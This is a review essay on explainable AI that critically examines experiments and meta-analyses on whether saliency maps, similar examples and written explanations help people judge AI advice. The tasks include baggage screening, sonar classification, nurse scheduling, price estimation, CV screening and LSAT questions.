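Each participant searched X-ray images of 39 bags for objects such as guns, knives and pliers. An AI system reported what it had found, and the participant agreed or disagreed. Participants could then open the bag, which showed them what was inside but took ten seconds, or go straight to a final answer. Unless they opened the bag, they did not find out during the task whether they or the AI had been right. They earned 15 cents for each correct answer on top of a fixed payment, and a clock counted down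 from 30 minutes.

The AI was right about the first 12 bags, wrong about the next three and right about the last 24. The researchers call these stages trust formation, trust violation and trust repair. For half of the participants, the three errors were false alarms, in which the AI reported an object in a harmless bag. For the other half, they were misses, which the researchers classed as more severe because a weapon could get onto an aircraft. The researchers created the errors by changing the AI's answers on bags that were easy to judge, so that people would notice them.

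Some participants saw only the AI's advice. Others also saw either a saliency map, made with a predecessor of Grad-CAM, or two similar objects from the AI's training images. The explanations appeared for every bag, only for difficult bags, or only on request. There were 12 groups with explanations and two without, each with about 20 people.

### Rejecting bad advice without losing trust

Acceptance fell sharply when the AI was wrong. Among the 121 people who saw either bare advice or an explanation for every bag, the odds of agreeing with the AI were about 73 times as high before the errors as during them. For example, someone who accepted 95% of the advice before the errors would have accepted about 21% during them.

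Wang and colleagues interpret the fall as a loss of trust, followed by a recovery. But the advice on those three bags was visibly wrong, so people could reject it without trusting the AI any less. The fall mainly shows that people were well calibrated on easy errors. If they had lost trust, they should have accepted less of the correct advice that followed, and they did not. The odds of agreement in the last stage were about 87 times those during the errors and roughly 1.2 times (87/73) those before them.

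Trust could still have dropped briefly, because an average over 24 bags would hide caution that lasted only a few bags. In a pilot study, people agreed with the AI less when they encountered three errors in a row than when they encountered one, so suspicion may have built up with each error. Agreement returned to its earlier level in both cases.

Participants also filled in a 12-item trust questionnaire before and after the task. Their ratings improved on nearly every item, so the questionnaire did not reveal the sharp drop in acceptance on the three bags. The ratings may have improved partly because the AI did better than participants expected. The researchers had told them that it was 84.7% accurate, which would mean about six errors in 39 bags, but it made only three.

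The timing of a trust rating could matter a great deal. Freel and colleagues (2025) describe emerging evidence of a recency bias, in which recent events affect trust more than earlier ones. If that applied here, a rating taken right after the third error would have been much lower than one taken 24 bags later. Wang and colleagues cite other research in which early errors did more damage than late ones. Their own experiment can't test this because the errors always came at the same point. They also acknowledge that the 12 correct answers at the start may have given people too good a first impression of the AI.

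### What the saliency map changed

Among the same 121 people, the saliency map had no significant effect, compared with bare advice, on agreement (p = .496), the accuracy of final decisions (p = .090), how often people opened bags, or any of the trust ratings. The display also did not significantly affect how acceptance changed across the three stages (p = .203). The experiment therefore provides no evidence that the map made trust fall less or recover faster, but with about 40 people per display and three errors each, it could have missed a modest effect.

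The similar objects did increase agreement with the AI, multiplying the odds by about 1.7 compared with advice alone and by about 1.5 compared with the saliency map. They did not make decisions significantly more accurate, so the effect looks like persuasion.

The researchers put more emphasis on comparing the two kinds of explanation, using data from 232 people. When the AI was wrong, the odds of agreeing with it were 0.30 times as high in the saliency groups as in the groups shown similar objects (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.56), and the saliency groups' final decisions were more accurate. When the AI was right, accuracy was about the same with either explanation. Wang and colleagues suggest that the saliency map let people see where the AI had focused on the wrong areas, while the similar objects gave them false confidence.

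That explanation can apply to only a minority of the people compared. When the AI missed an object, it had nothing to highlight, so participants received at most a sentence saying that it had found nothing. People who got explanations only for difficult bags saw none during the errors, because all the error bags were easy. A map could therefore have exposed an error in only two of the six saliency groups, about 40 of 120 people, and half of those people had to ask for it. The reported comparison combines all six groups. The difference may come from those 40 people, or from habits formed over the first 12 bags. For instance, a map keeps people looking at the bag, while pictures of similar objects draw their eyes away from it.

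The result also conflicts with the mushroom experiments, in which similar photographs helped people more than Grad-CAM did. Wang and colleagues point out that their examples all came from the category the AI had named, so participants had no rival category to compare. This can't be the whole reason, because Nguyen's participants also saw photographs only from the suggested category, and on everyday objects they still judged labels better than people who saw no photographs. The type of task may matter more, because in baggage screening people have to find a familiar object in a cluttered picture, and a photograph of another pair of scissors doesn't help them find the pair in the bag.

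A map may not add much to that search either. Hsiao and colleagues studied AI systems that detect objects in images and found that seeing a system's output improved people's understanding of it, particularly of its false alarms, but that adding saliency maps brought no further benefit. Their analysis of where people look suggests this is because people already attended to the features that mattered to the AI, much as someone who reads that a bag contains scissors will look for scissors without a map.

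### Misses and false alarms

Among people who saw explanations, those who had encountered misses rated the AI as having more integrity and being less harmful than those who had encountered false alarms, even though misses are the more severe error. The group that had encountered misses also accepted slightly more of the AI's advice afterwards (odds ratio 1.21, 95% confidence interval 1.004 to 1.46). This effect is small, equivalent to accepting 91.6% of the advice instead of 90%.

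People also checked false alarms more often than misses. The odds of opening a bag were 3.4 times as high for false alarms as for misses. Among people who could request explanations, the odds of requesting one were about 30 times as high for false alarms.

Much of this is sensible. A person who sees a knife in a bag that the AI has cleared knows that the AI is wrong and doesn't need to open the bag. A person who can't see a knife that the AI reports may have overlooked it, so opening the bag is worth the ten seconds it takes. People also had little reason to request an explanation of a miss, since the explanation was one uninformative sentence. Wang and colleagues suggest that the pictures accompanying false alarms made the AI's faults more obvious and so lowered people's opinion of it. The comparison does not include people given only the advice, who might have resented false alarms just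 as much.

People requested explanations less often after the errors than before (odds ratio 0.43). The researchers think this may reflect a decline in trust, but acceptance had not declined. People may have learned what the explanations looked like, or wanted to save time. Those who could choose when to see an explanation rated the AI as more trustworthy and dependable than those who saw one for every bag. The questionnaire had 12 items with several comparisons for each, so some differences of this kind would arise by chance.

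### Sonar operators who liked the heatmaps

Mine hunters also search images for dangerous objects. According to *Situation Awareness Information Requirements for Mine-Hunter's Sonar Operators*, a conference talk on the work, operators must search large bodies of water and tell mines from harmless debris on the seafloor, which can be mentally exhausting. Neural networks can classify sonar images almost as well as experts, but navies have been slow to accept them. In *AI Explainability and Acceptance*, Richard and colleagues (2024) tested whether heatmaps would make such a network more useful.

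The images came from synthetic aperture sonar, which combines many echoes into a detailed picture of the seabed. The researchers generated heatmaps with several methods and had operators classify images with different levels of help, from none to the network's classification with a heatmap. The heatmaps did not improve the operators' classifications and slowed their responses, but half of the operators saw some use in them.

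*A Deep SAS ATR explainability framework assessment*, which appears to describe the same research, lists the measures as the probability of classification, the probability of a false alarm, the time taken and the operators' opinions. Neither report's abstract gives the number of operators or trials, so "half" could mean three people or thirty, and the tests may have been too small to detect a modest improvement.

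The sonar operators may have become more willing to agree with the network even though their performance didn't change. If an operator and the network are equally accurate at telling mines from other objects, each is right in half of their disagreements. Siding with the network more often would then leave accuracy unchanged, as with the hotel reviews, where the AI was right half the time. Better calibration would raise accuracy, so the sonar result is evidence against a large improvement in calibration.

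The operators who saw some use in the heatmaps may have valued something other than accuracy. A map might satisfy their curiosity about an unfamiliar system, or reassure them that the system was responding to the object and not to a ripple in the sand. They may also have been thinking of how they could use the maps with more practice. But their approval is no better a guide to performance than the air traffic controllers' stated willingness to use their displays.

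Heatmaps slowed operators' responses without any measurable benefit. The delay would have been reasonable if operators had used the time to catch errors. It adds up over a large area of seabed. In a hypothetical search, three extra seconds on each of 1,000 objects would add 50 minutes. Heatmaps did not slow workers down in factory inspection, however, probably because time spent looking at the map replaced time spent searching the board.

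*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review of experiments with saliency maps, found that outside standard image classification, the convincing benefits came from tasks where people needed to know where to look and which local features to attend to. A sonar operator classifying an object already in view may be more like the mushroom pickers, who knew where to look but not what they were looking at.

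### When real targets are rare

About two-thirds of the bags in the screening experiment contained a forbidden object, whereas at an airport harmless bags vastly outnumber dangerous ones. Wang and colleagues list this as a limitation and warn that it could have affected people's vigilance, decisions and trust. This difference also changes which errors people encounter.

Write $\pi$ for the share of bags that contain a threat, $s$ for the share of threats that the AI detects, and $f$ for the share of harmless bags that it flags by mistake. The chance that a flagged bag really contains a threat is

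$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s+(1-\pi)f}$$

and the chance that a cleared bag hides one is

$$\frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s)+(1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

The table applies these formulas to an invented AI that detects 95% of threats and flags 5% of harmless bags.

| Bags with a threat | Flagged bags that contain one | Cleared bags that hide one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in 3 | 97% | About 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | About 1 in 19,000 |

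Nearly all of the AI's alarms are correct in the laboratory, but only one in fifty is correct at work. Screeners would get plenty of practice at rejecting false alarms, and a heatmap could make that quicker by showing which harmless object caused the alarm. But they might get so used to dismissing alarms that they also dismiss the real ones. An experiment in which most alarms are correct can't show whether a heatmap would prevent this.

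Misses are harder to deal with. A screener who handled 1,000 bags a day would encounter about one a month and would probably never find out, because nobody opens a bag that both the AI and the screener have cleared. Participants in the experiment encountered three misses in a row, and the objects were fairly easy to see. Real misses are likely to involve objects that are hard to see, and they come after thousands of cleared bags that were harmless. People also tend to give up sooner when they are searching for something they hardly ever find.

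A saliency map that appears only when the AI detects something can't help a screener catch a threat the AI missed, and its absence may even reassure the screener. An anomaly map like those used in factory inspection might work better, because it can show a faint patch even on an item that the AI has cleared.

Experience on the job could therefore make screeners wary of alarms, which they can check, perhaps with help from a heatmap, while giving them no reason to be wary of clearances, where the more serious errors are. Wang and colleagues have begun a field study with officers of the US Transportation Security Administration. If threats are as rare as in the example, researchers would have to plant threats that the AI misses among the ordinary bags to find out how often officers notice them.

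## Acceptance without checking in nurse scheduling and price estimation

Half of the sonar operators found the heatmaps somewhat useful, although the heatmaps did not improve their classifications. An explanation can raise trust or acceptance because people check it and find that it supports the advice, or because they may feel reassured that the system has given any reason at all. Several experiments on office decisions offer evidence on which of these happens. Most used text or charts, so they can suggest how a heatmap might persuade people but not whether it does.

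### Short reasons for changing a shift

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested written explanations with 16 staff at a hospital. Twelve were ward managers or assistant managers, who draw up the rosters, and four were registered nurses. The system suggested changes to single shifts, such as giving a nurse a day off when it forecast too many staff. It looked for the changes that most reduced a penalty score for overstaffing, understaffing and broken working-time rules.

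Each participant used one version with explanations and one without, in varying order. Both versions showed six suggestions, which participants accepted or declined one by one. Each explanation was a few words of grey text, such as "reduction of overstaffing", that named the part of the penalty the suggested change would reduce most. Participants wore eye-tracking glasses and thought aloud as they worked.

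| Measure | Without explanations | With explanations | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted (average, of 6) | 4.44 | 4.50 | No (p = .729) |
| Confidence in own decisions (1–7) | 5.69 | 5.75 | No (p = .890) |
| Trust rating | 5.35 | 5.32 | No |
| Rating of how explainable the system was | 5.25 | 5.28 | No |
| Share of looking time on the advice (median) | 18.8% | 23.7% | Yes (p = .037) |
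| Share of looking time on the roster (median) | 71.2% | 63.5% | Yes (p = .020) |

In the interviews, 11 people called the explanations meaningful and useful, and five said the explanations made them more willing to act on the advice. Yet they accepted almost exactly as many suggestions as before. Three people had not noticed the explanations.

Participants who rated the system as more explainable also trusted it more (r = .71), but this doesn't show that explanations raise trust. When the researchers added explanations, neither rating changed. Someone who rates a system highly for clarity will probably rate it highly for trust as well. The researchers also appear to have pooled all 80 questionnaires, five from each of 16 people, because they report correlations as small as .27 as significant, which would be impossible with 16 data points. Three of the five questionnaires were about staffing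 forecasts, not the advice.

### Did the explanations replace checking?

Rollwagen and colleagues conclude from the eye-tracking data that the explanations replaced independent verification and served as reassurance. They may be right, but other accounts fit their data at least as well.

With explanations, participants looked at the advice for 14 seconds longer on average and at the roster for 20 seconds less, while their total looking time stayed at about 162 seconds. Some shift towards the advice was inevitable because the explanations added text to read. Participants still spent about 104 seconds looking at the roster, or 17 seconds for each suggestion. The explanations may also have made checking quicker, since a planner who reads "reduction of overstaffing" knows which number to check in the top row of the roster, which shows how many staff are on each shift.

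If the explanations had reassured people, trust, confidence or acceptance should have risen, but none did. With only 16 people, the study could have missed a modest rise. Acceptance also had little room to increase, because at least half the participants accepted five or six suggestions even without a reason. The study did not include deliberately wrong suggestions, which would have shown whether people with explanations had stopped checking.

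In another part of the study, adding a shaded band to the staffing forecasts to show how uncertain they were lowered participants' average confidence from 5.00 to 3.94 out of 7. Many participants misread the band, thinking uncertainty was greatest where the band was highest rather than where it was widest. A note on how to read it did not fix the mistake.

### Reasons that contain no information

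Rollwagen and colleagues compare their explanations to placebic ones, which have the form of a reason but contain no information, such as "We suggest this change because it would improve the roster." The idea comes from social psychology, where people complied more readily with a request that came with a justification, even an empty one.

In 2019, Eiband and colleagues tested the idea with an AI app that recommended food. They compared recommendations with no explanation, a placebic (empty) one and a real one, and found that placebic explanations could produce about as much trust as real ones. This small laboratory study measured trust ratings, so it doesn't show that people would accept wrong advice for an empty reason.

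The most direct test of reassurance is a placebic condition, in which advice comes with an empty reason. Any difference between bare advice and advice with a placebic explanation must come from the mere presence of a reason, and any further difference between a placebic explanation and a real one comes from the content of the explanation. The nurse-scheduling study had no such condition, and "reduction of overstaffing" is not an empty reason, because a planner can check whether it is true.

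Nguyen and colleagues came closest to testing a placebic heatmap with one that marked the most conspicuous object in a photograph, regardless of what the classifier had done. People who saw it accepted slightly fewer dog-breed labels, both right and wrong, than people who saw only the classifier's confidence. A coloured overlay therefore doesn't automatically persuade people, at least when they also see a confidence score and typical photographs of the breed.

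### Car prices and an AI that was wrong half the time

*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) examined how explanations might affect acceptance through trust and responsibility. The researchers asked 200 people online to judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants rated the task's difficulty at 5.78 out of 7 on average. They made a first judgement, saw the AI's and could then change their own. Nobody told them whether they had been right.

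For 102 of the participants, the display also showed how features of the car had influenced the AI's answer. The researchers calculated these influences with SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the input features. The AI was initially 98% accurate, so the researchers altered some of its input data to produce obvious errors, until half of its recommendations were wrong.

They counted positive consultations, in which a person corrects an initial error after correct advice, and negative consultations, in which a person abandons a correct answer after wrong advice. RAIR and RSR track the same events. The average participant had 0.60 positive consultations and 0.995 negative ones, so the advice reduced the average number of correct answers by about 0.4 out of 12.

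That loss does not prove that people were worse than chance at judging the AI's answers. Someone who is usually right has more right answers to lose than errors to correct. If people initially got 62% of answers right and switched equally often after right and wrong advice, the ratio of gains to losses would be the same as the one observed. Rates such as RAIR and RSR would have adjusted for this, but the researchers analysed counts.

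The explanations made little difference to the number of negative consultations (correlation of .105) or positive ones (.039). Neither correlation is statistically significant, since with 200 people the threshold is about .14. The study's main findings come from what participants said about the AI afterwards.

### How mediation analysis works

Mediation analysis estimates how much of an association between two variables runs through a third, called the mediator. Matschak and colleagues started with perceived transparency, which is how clearly participants felt they could see the AI's reasoning. Their mediators were trust in the AI's competence and how much participants held the AI responsible for the outcome. People who hold the AI responsible may feel less need to check its answers.

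Write $c$ for the total association between transparency and negative consultations. Write $a_1$ and $a_2$ for the paths from transparency to trust and to responsibility, $b_1$ and $b_2$ for the paths from those two to negative consultations, and $c'$ for what remains. Then

$$c = c' + a_1b_1 + a_2b_2$$

With the values from the study, in standard deviations, this gives

$$0.173 = -0.255 + (0.796 \times 0.265) + (0.664 \times 0.327)$$

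The direct path is negative, meaning that among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible, those who found it more transparent abandoned fewer right answers. But people who found it more transparent also tended to trust it more and hold it more responsible, and both were associated with abandoning more right answers. These two indirect paths, 0.211 and 0.217, outweigh the direct one. Matschak and colleagues conclude that transparency helps people resist wrong advice but also encourages them to follow it.

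### Why the paths do not prove causes

The researchers randomised only whether people saw explanations, not transparency, trust or responsibility, so the causal links between these three and people's decisions are assumptions. Participants also rated the AI after estimating the prices of all 12 cars. Someone who has just changed four answers to match the AI's has a reason to call it competent, since otherwise the changes look foolish. People who generally defer to computers might also give high ratings and follow more advice without either causing the other.

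The direct path is particularly fragile. Transparency's simple correlation with negative consultations is positive (.139) and becomes negative only when the model holds trust and responsibility constant. Trust and transparency correlate so strongly (.774) that few people had much of one without the other. The claim that transparency reduces overreliance therefore applies to a rather unusual group of people.

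Matschak and colleagues compared their model with two alternatives. One, in which trust and responsibility influence each other, fitted only 1.3 points worse on the criterion they used, a difference statisticians usually treat as negligible. Neither alternative included an effect of people's decisions on their ratings.

They also overemphasize a contrast between right and wrong advice. The paths through trust and responsibility were significant for negative consultations but not for positive ones, which they describe as a paradox. Yet the total association with transparency was almost the same for both, at .174 for positive consultations and .173 for negative ones. People who thought they understood the AI followed it more, to about the same extent whether it was right or wrong, which is the pattern of persuasion.

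To test whether responsibility matters, researchers would have to vary it directly, for example by telling a random half of participants that they must justify each decision to someone. The paper recommends reminders such as "Final decision authority remains with you", but the experiment did not include them.

Khanna, Wang and colleagues inferred trust from people's choices instead of ratings. In their experiment, 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnostic decisions and earned money for accuracy. Explanations, whose form the abstract doesn't specify, raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. From the students' choices, the researchers estimated that they treated an AI with explanations as about 15 percentage points more accurate than it was. This fits the idea that an explanation raises people's opinion of a system as a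 whole, although the estimate depends on a model of how the students weighed the evidence.

Displays with more information can have the same effect. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* also tested a display that combined explanations in words with separate advice from each type of data. People accepted right advice more often with this display than when they saw only the AI's overall advice (77.4% versus 67.8%), but they also accepted wrong advice more often (64.6% versus 56.2%). The share of cases in which they relied on the AI appropriately rose by five percentage points, almost entirely because the AI was right in 75% of cases.

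### Heatmaps on job applications

Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024) used heatmaps on text in *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*. In five online experiments, 1,403 people acted as recruiters for a car company and judged whether applicants met the criteria for a senior post. Each read 16 two-page CVs, half of them from suitable applicants. An AI system's advice was right for 75% of the CVs.

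The first two experiments compared advice labelled as coming from an AI with advice labelled as coming from a colleague, and neither experiment included explanations. Neither the label nor experience made much difference. Wrong advice lowered accuracy from 68.2% to 57.6% among students, and from 68.2% to 55.9% among people who worked in human resources.

The next two experiments added a heatmap to the CV, with darker colours on words that had more influence on the AI's advice. Participants had 60 seconds for each CV in one experiment and unlimited time in the other. The fifth experiment used bar charts showing the AI's rating of how fully the applicant met each criterion.

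The table gives the percentage of recommendations people accepted, calculated for a typical participant and CV from the coefficients of the paper's statistical models.

| Explanation | Right advice: bare | Right advice: explained | Wrong advice: bare | Wrong advice: explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap, 60 seconds | 81% | 80% | 41% | 35% |
| Heatmap, unlimited time | 77% | 80% | 33% | 40% |
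| Bar chart | 78% | 80% | 36% | 35% |

None of the explanations significantly changed accuracy, either overall or differently for right and wrong advice. The estimated effects of the heatmap even went in opposite directions in the two heatmap experiments. Cecil and colleagues removed the time limit in one of them to give people a better chance to use the heatmap, but the estimates suggest that the heatmap then made people more willing to agree with wrong advice. That experiment had only 95 people in its two advice groups, so the reversal may well be due to chance.

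In the first heatmap experiment, accuracy was 74.4% with heatmaps and 73.7% with bare advice, so the heatmap added less than a percentage point. The result could easily be mistaken for a success because only the heatmap group was significantly more accurate than people with no advice, who scored 70.6%. Accepting every recommendation would have given 75%.

People rated the wrong advice they followed about as highly as the right advice they followed, so they probably had not noticed the errors. The bar charts raised people's confidence by about a third of a point out of seven when the advice was wrong, but not when it was right. Cecil and colleagues suggest that the charts made errors easier to spot, so people felt surer about overruling the advice. But people with charts overruled wrong advice hardly more often than people without them, so some of the extra confidence may have been unjustified.

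The criteria for these applicants were strict, and the CVs contained the information needed to apply them, so people could in principle have checked every recommendation. As with the biographies, the heatmap showed which words influenced the AI's recommendation, but people still had to compare the applicant's career with the list of requirements themselves.

### Text for visual puzzles and law school questions

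An explanation may reassure people in one task and help them check the AI's advice in another. Cohen, Feng and Bloch tested written explanations from a large language model in three experiments. Some used Raven's matrices, puzzles in which people choose the shape that completes a visual pattern. Others used logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

The first version of their paper describes a "Persuasion Paradox", in which fluent explanations make people more confident and more reliant on the AI without reliably making them more accurate. This happened with the visual puzzles, where explanations raised confidence but did not improve accuracy beyond what the AI's answer alone achieved, and people recovered from the AI's errors much less often. Showing the AI's estimated probabilities worked better.

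The results on the LSAT questions were very different. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, the revised version of August 2026, gives the figures for four displays. Recovery means reaching the right answer despite wrong advice. This is harder than only rejecting the advice, because each question has several possible answers.

| Shown with the advice | Right advice accepted | Recovery from wrong advice | Accuracy |
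|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Estimated probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by the language model | 88–96% | 37–49% | 72.5% |

The ranges in the last row are calculated. Accuracy in the first three rows is exactly what one would expect if the AI was right on 60% of the questions. The paper says that the language model's explanations had the highest recovery rate, though it was still below 50%. The percentages fit groups of 20 people who answered ten questions each.

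If that is correct, the explanations raised acceptance of right advice by at least 25 points and also helped people recover from wrong advice. People with explanations were right 72.5% of the time, more often than the AI. Designers hope for this result, as with heatmap A in the hundred cases, but it rests on only four wrong recommendations. An argument about an LSAT question refers to sentences that the reader can look up, and noticing a flawed step may lead the reader to the right answer. A verbal description of a visual pattern is harder to check against the picture.

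The revision changes the emphasis more than the findings, since the first version already reported that language model explanations worked best on the LSAT. The new title, ending in "Different Strategies for Different Tasks", fits the results better than a general paradox does. The first version also described trust, confidence and perceived clarity as poor predictors of performance. According to the revision, people on the LSAT task gave the best ratings to the display that they performed best with. Ratings can therefore match performance, but accuracy data are needed to tell when they do.

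### Making people answer first

Cognitive forcing interrupts quick, intuitive decisions so that people think before they accept advice. The simplest method is to require the person's own answer before showing the AI's. Other methods impose a short wait or ask the person a question about the advice. In the best-known experiment, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that such methods reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did, but people gave the worst ratings to the methods that reduced it most.

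Many studies of explanations already include cognitive forcing without treating it as such, because they ask participants for an answer before showing them the AI's advice in order to calculate measures such as RAIR. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) points out that some experiments ask for this first answer and others don't. This seems to matter, because people in Xu and colleagues' skin experiments coped better with wrong advice after judging the photograph themselves.

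Answering first is far from complete protection against wrong advice. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, had 108 people answer 20 questions each about planning meals for someone with diabetes, first alone, then with the AI's suggestion, and then with one of six kinds of additional support. When the advice was wrong, people abandoned 94 of their 203 right answers (46%). When it was right, they corrected 200 of their 481 errors (42%). Their accuracy rose from 64.6% to 67.5%, while the AI was right on 77.5% of the questions. Everyone answered first, so the study can't show how much worse people would have done otherwise.

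The additional support had mixed results. Seeing the AI's confidence next to their own improved people's accuracy (p = .004). Accuracy did not improve significantly when the AI asked them questions about its suggestion (p = .302) or when they gave feedback of their own (p = .674), although giving feedback made them engage more with the task. Chen and colleagues believe these methods demanded too much effort and made people too suspicious of the AI. A visual display of what the AI had attended to, the closest of the six to a heatmap, did not significantly increase engagement (p = .776). People who saw this display rated the system as more reliable after using it, but so did people in other groups, who may have become used to it. The paper is inconsistent about whether text or visual explanations improved accuracy. Each group had only 18 people.

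Forcing people to think can also make them reject good advice. When an AI is right 80% of the time, right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by four to one. So on yes-or-no decisions, a method that lowers the acceptance rate for wrong advice by ten percentage points improves accuracy only if it raises the rejection rate for right advice by less than 2.5 points. Clinicians in several of the medical studies already rejected too much right advice, and making them commit to a diagnosis first could make this worse.

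One way to limit the burden is to ask people for their own judgement only where the AI is likely to be wrong. On Cohen and colleagues' visual puzzles, a policy that left uncertain cases to people and automated the rest led to significantly higher accuracy than explanations did. Such a policy depends on the AI's uncertainty estimates being accurate. The aid in the ship experiment was overconfident on hard trials, so the policy could have sent people too few of the cases where they were most needed.

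## Results pooled across studies

Many of the experiments so far were too small to detect a modest effect, and their results conflict. A meta-analysis combines such results statistically and gives more weight to the more precise ones. Haag (2026) did this for experiments on explained AI advice in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (XAI is short for explainable AI). People who saw explanations decided slightly better than people who saw only the advice, but the difference is so small that it is not statistically significant when Haag excludes the weakest studies.

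### Which experiments Haag included

Haag searched three academic databases and found 786 articles after removing duplicates. Ten met all the criteria. Following citations to and from relevant articles added another 17. The 27 articles report 33 experiments.

Haag included only experiments that measured how often people decided correctly and had a control group with either no AI or AI advice without an explanation. Three types of explanation were eligible: feature attributions, which show how much parts of the input influenced the output; similar examples; and counterfactuals, which show what change in the input would have changed the output. Haag excluded experiments in which people guessed what the model would predict. Experiments in which the same person worked with several displays were also excluded, because practice with one could affect performance with the next. This last rule excludes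 designs like Kayser's chest X-ray experiment and the brain-scan study by Gaube and colleagues.

The search terms included "feature attribution" and the names of methods such as LIME and SHAP, but not "heatmap", "saliency" or "Grad-CAM". This may be why the list is missing Senoner's experiments, which compared heatmaps with scores alone in separate groups.

### An average gain of about one decision in a hundred

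Because tasks differ in how widely people's scores vary, Haag converted each result into a standardised mean difference, which expresses the gap between two groups in units of that variation:

$$g = J\,\frac{\bar{x}_E-\bar{x}_C}{s}, \qquad J \approx 1-\frac{3}{4N-9}$$

Here $\bar{x}_E$ and $\bar{x}_C$ are the average shares of correct decisions among people given explanations and people in the control group, $s$ is the standard deviation of people's scores, and $N$ is the number of people. The factor $J$ slightly shrinks estimates from small groups, which otherwise tend to be too large.

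The last row of the table gives the pooled effects as the chance that a randomly chosen person with explained advice scores higher than a randomly chosen person from the control group. A 50% chance would mean no difference.

| | Explained advice vs no AI | Explained advice vs bare advice |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 4,589 | 7,706 |
| Comparisons | 38 | 68 |
| Pooled effect (95% confidence interval) | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |
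| Variation beyond chance (I²) | 86% | 50% |
| Chance of scoring higher | 64% | 53% |

Only the comparison with AI advice alone isolates the effect of the explanations. The comparison with no AI also includes the effect of the advice itself, which is probably most of the benefit.

If everyone is 70% accurate and makes 20 decisions, luck alone gives their scores a standard deviation of about ten percentage points. With that standard deviation, an effect of 0.09 means that explanations add 0.9 correct decisions per hundred, with an interval from 0.1 to 1.6. AI advice with explanations adds about five per hundred compared with no AI.

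The standardised effect size also has a weakness. It can differ between two experiments that found the same benefit, just because one was longer. Suppose an explanation adds two percentage points of accuracy. With 20 decisions per person, the standardised effect is about 0.20. With 80 decisions, more of the chance variation averages out, so the standard deviation halves and the effect rises to 0.39.

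A gain this small could come entirely from persuasion. Under Schoeffer and colleagues' formula, people advised by an AI that is right 80% of the time would gain the whole 0.9 by accepting 1.5 more recommendations per hundred without checking them. Haag could not test whether the effect depends on the AI's accuracy, because most of the articles gave too little information or varied too little. Haag also lists calibration of trust among the outcomes the analysis leaves out.

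### Outliers, weak studies and missing results

Results that measure the same effect still differ by chance, so Haag estimated how much of the variation goes beyond that. If $k$ results have a weighted spread of $Q$ around their average, chance alone would produce a $Q$ of about $k-1$. The share left over is

$$I^2=\frac{Q-(k-1)}{Q}$$

For the comparison with bare advice, I² is (133.48 − 67) / 133.48, or 50%. The average of 0.09 may therefore combine some explanations that help a good deal with others that do harm.

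Five of the 68 comparisons account for most of the excess variation. Leaving them out lowered I² to 15% but changed the average only to 0.10, so the overall result depends little on them. They could still be the most informative comparisons for designers, who need to know what made those explanations work unusually well or badly.

The 68 comparisons come from fewer than 68 experiments, because experiments often tested several explanations against one control group. Haag divided the size of each control group among its comparisons so that no participant counted more than once. This adjustment does not account for the task and cases that comparisons from the same experiment also share, so the interval may be too narrow.

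Haag also rated each experiment's risk of bias with a standard checklist that covers items such as whether researchers assigned people to groups at random and whether they could have chosen which results to report. Seventeen experiments had a low risk, twelve raised some concerns and four had a high risk.

| Risk of bias | Effect compared with bare advice | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
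| Low | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| High | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

The three levels differ significantly (p = .02). Without the high-risk experiments, the pooled effect falls to 0.07, and its interval of −0.01 to 0.15 includes zero. Haag concludes that the true contribution of explanations is probably even smaller than the main estimate. However, four high-risk experiments are weak evidence of a trend, and the comparison with no AI points in the opposite direction, with an effect of 0.62 in low-risk experiments and 0.37 in those with some concerns. The paper reports p = .02 for the middle row of the table, which is inconsistent with an interval that includes zero.

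Researchers are more likely to publish a small study if it finds a large effect, which can inflate a pooled estimate. Egger's test checks for this bias by testing whether the least precise studies report the largest effects. Haag found no sign of it in either comparison (p = .52 against bare advice, p = .66 against no AI). The test cannot detect every kind of missing result. Haag had to drop eight articles, for example, because they did not report how much people's scores varied and their authors did not reply to emails.

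### Earlier syntheses

Schemmer and colleagues published the first meta-analysis on this question in 2022, covering nine articles. According to Haag, they too found an overall benefit over no AI and only a small, non-significant effect of explanations over advice alone. Haag's estimate of this effect is about as small but draws on three times as many articles, which is probably why it reached significance.

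In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone compared people who had AI help with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two, but better than people without AI. Haag also found that people did better with AI than without it, but did not compare them with the AI working alone, so Haag's results don't show whether the combination does worse than the better of the two. Even if explanations add one correct decision in a hundred, people could still do much worse than the AI that advises them.

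### Heatmaps within the pooled results

Haag's analysis does not estimate the effect of heatmaps separately. The closest category, feature attribution, had an effect of 0.11 over bare advice (0.02 to 0.19). Neither similar examples (0.07) nor counterfactuals (−0.02) had a significant effect. The differences between the three types were not significant (p = .49), so these results do not show that feature attribution is the best type.

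Most of the feature attributions take forms other than image heatmaps, such as highlighted words in hotel reviews, beer reviews and offensive tweets, or charts of the factors behind a loan decision. Only about six of the 27 articles tested attributions on images: Nguyen's study of dogs and everyday objects, three studies of mushrooms, one of rotten strawberries and one of street scenes. Haag classifies the first two mushroom experiments as feature attribution alone, although their explanations also included similar photographs.

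*How explainable AI affects human performance* examines heatmaps separately from other explanations. It reviews 68 experiments from 52 publications, all using saliency maps computed from real neural networks, and sorts the results by task, method and other factors. According to the review, the earlier syntheses by Schemmer and by Fok and Weld each included only two or three studies of image classification, too few to support conclusions about saliency maps.

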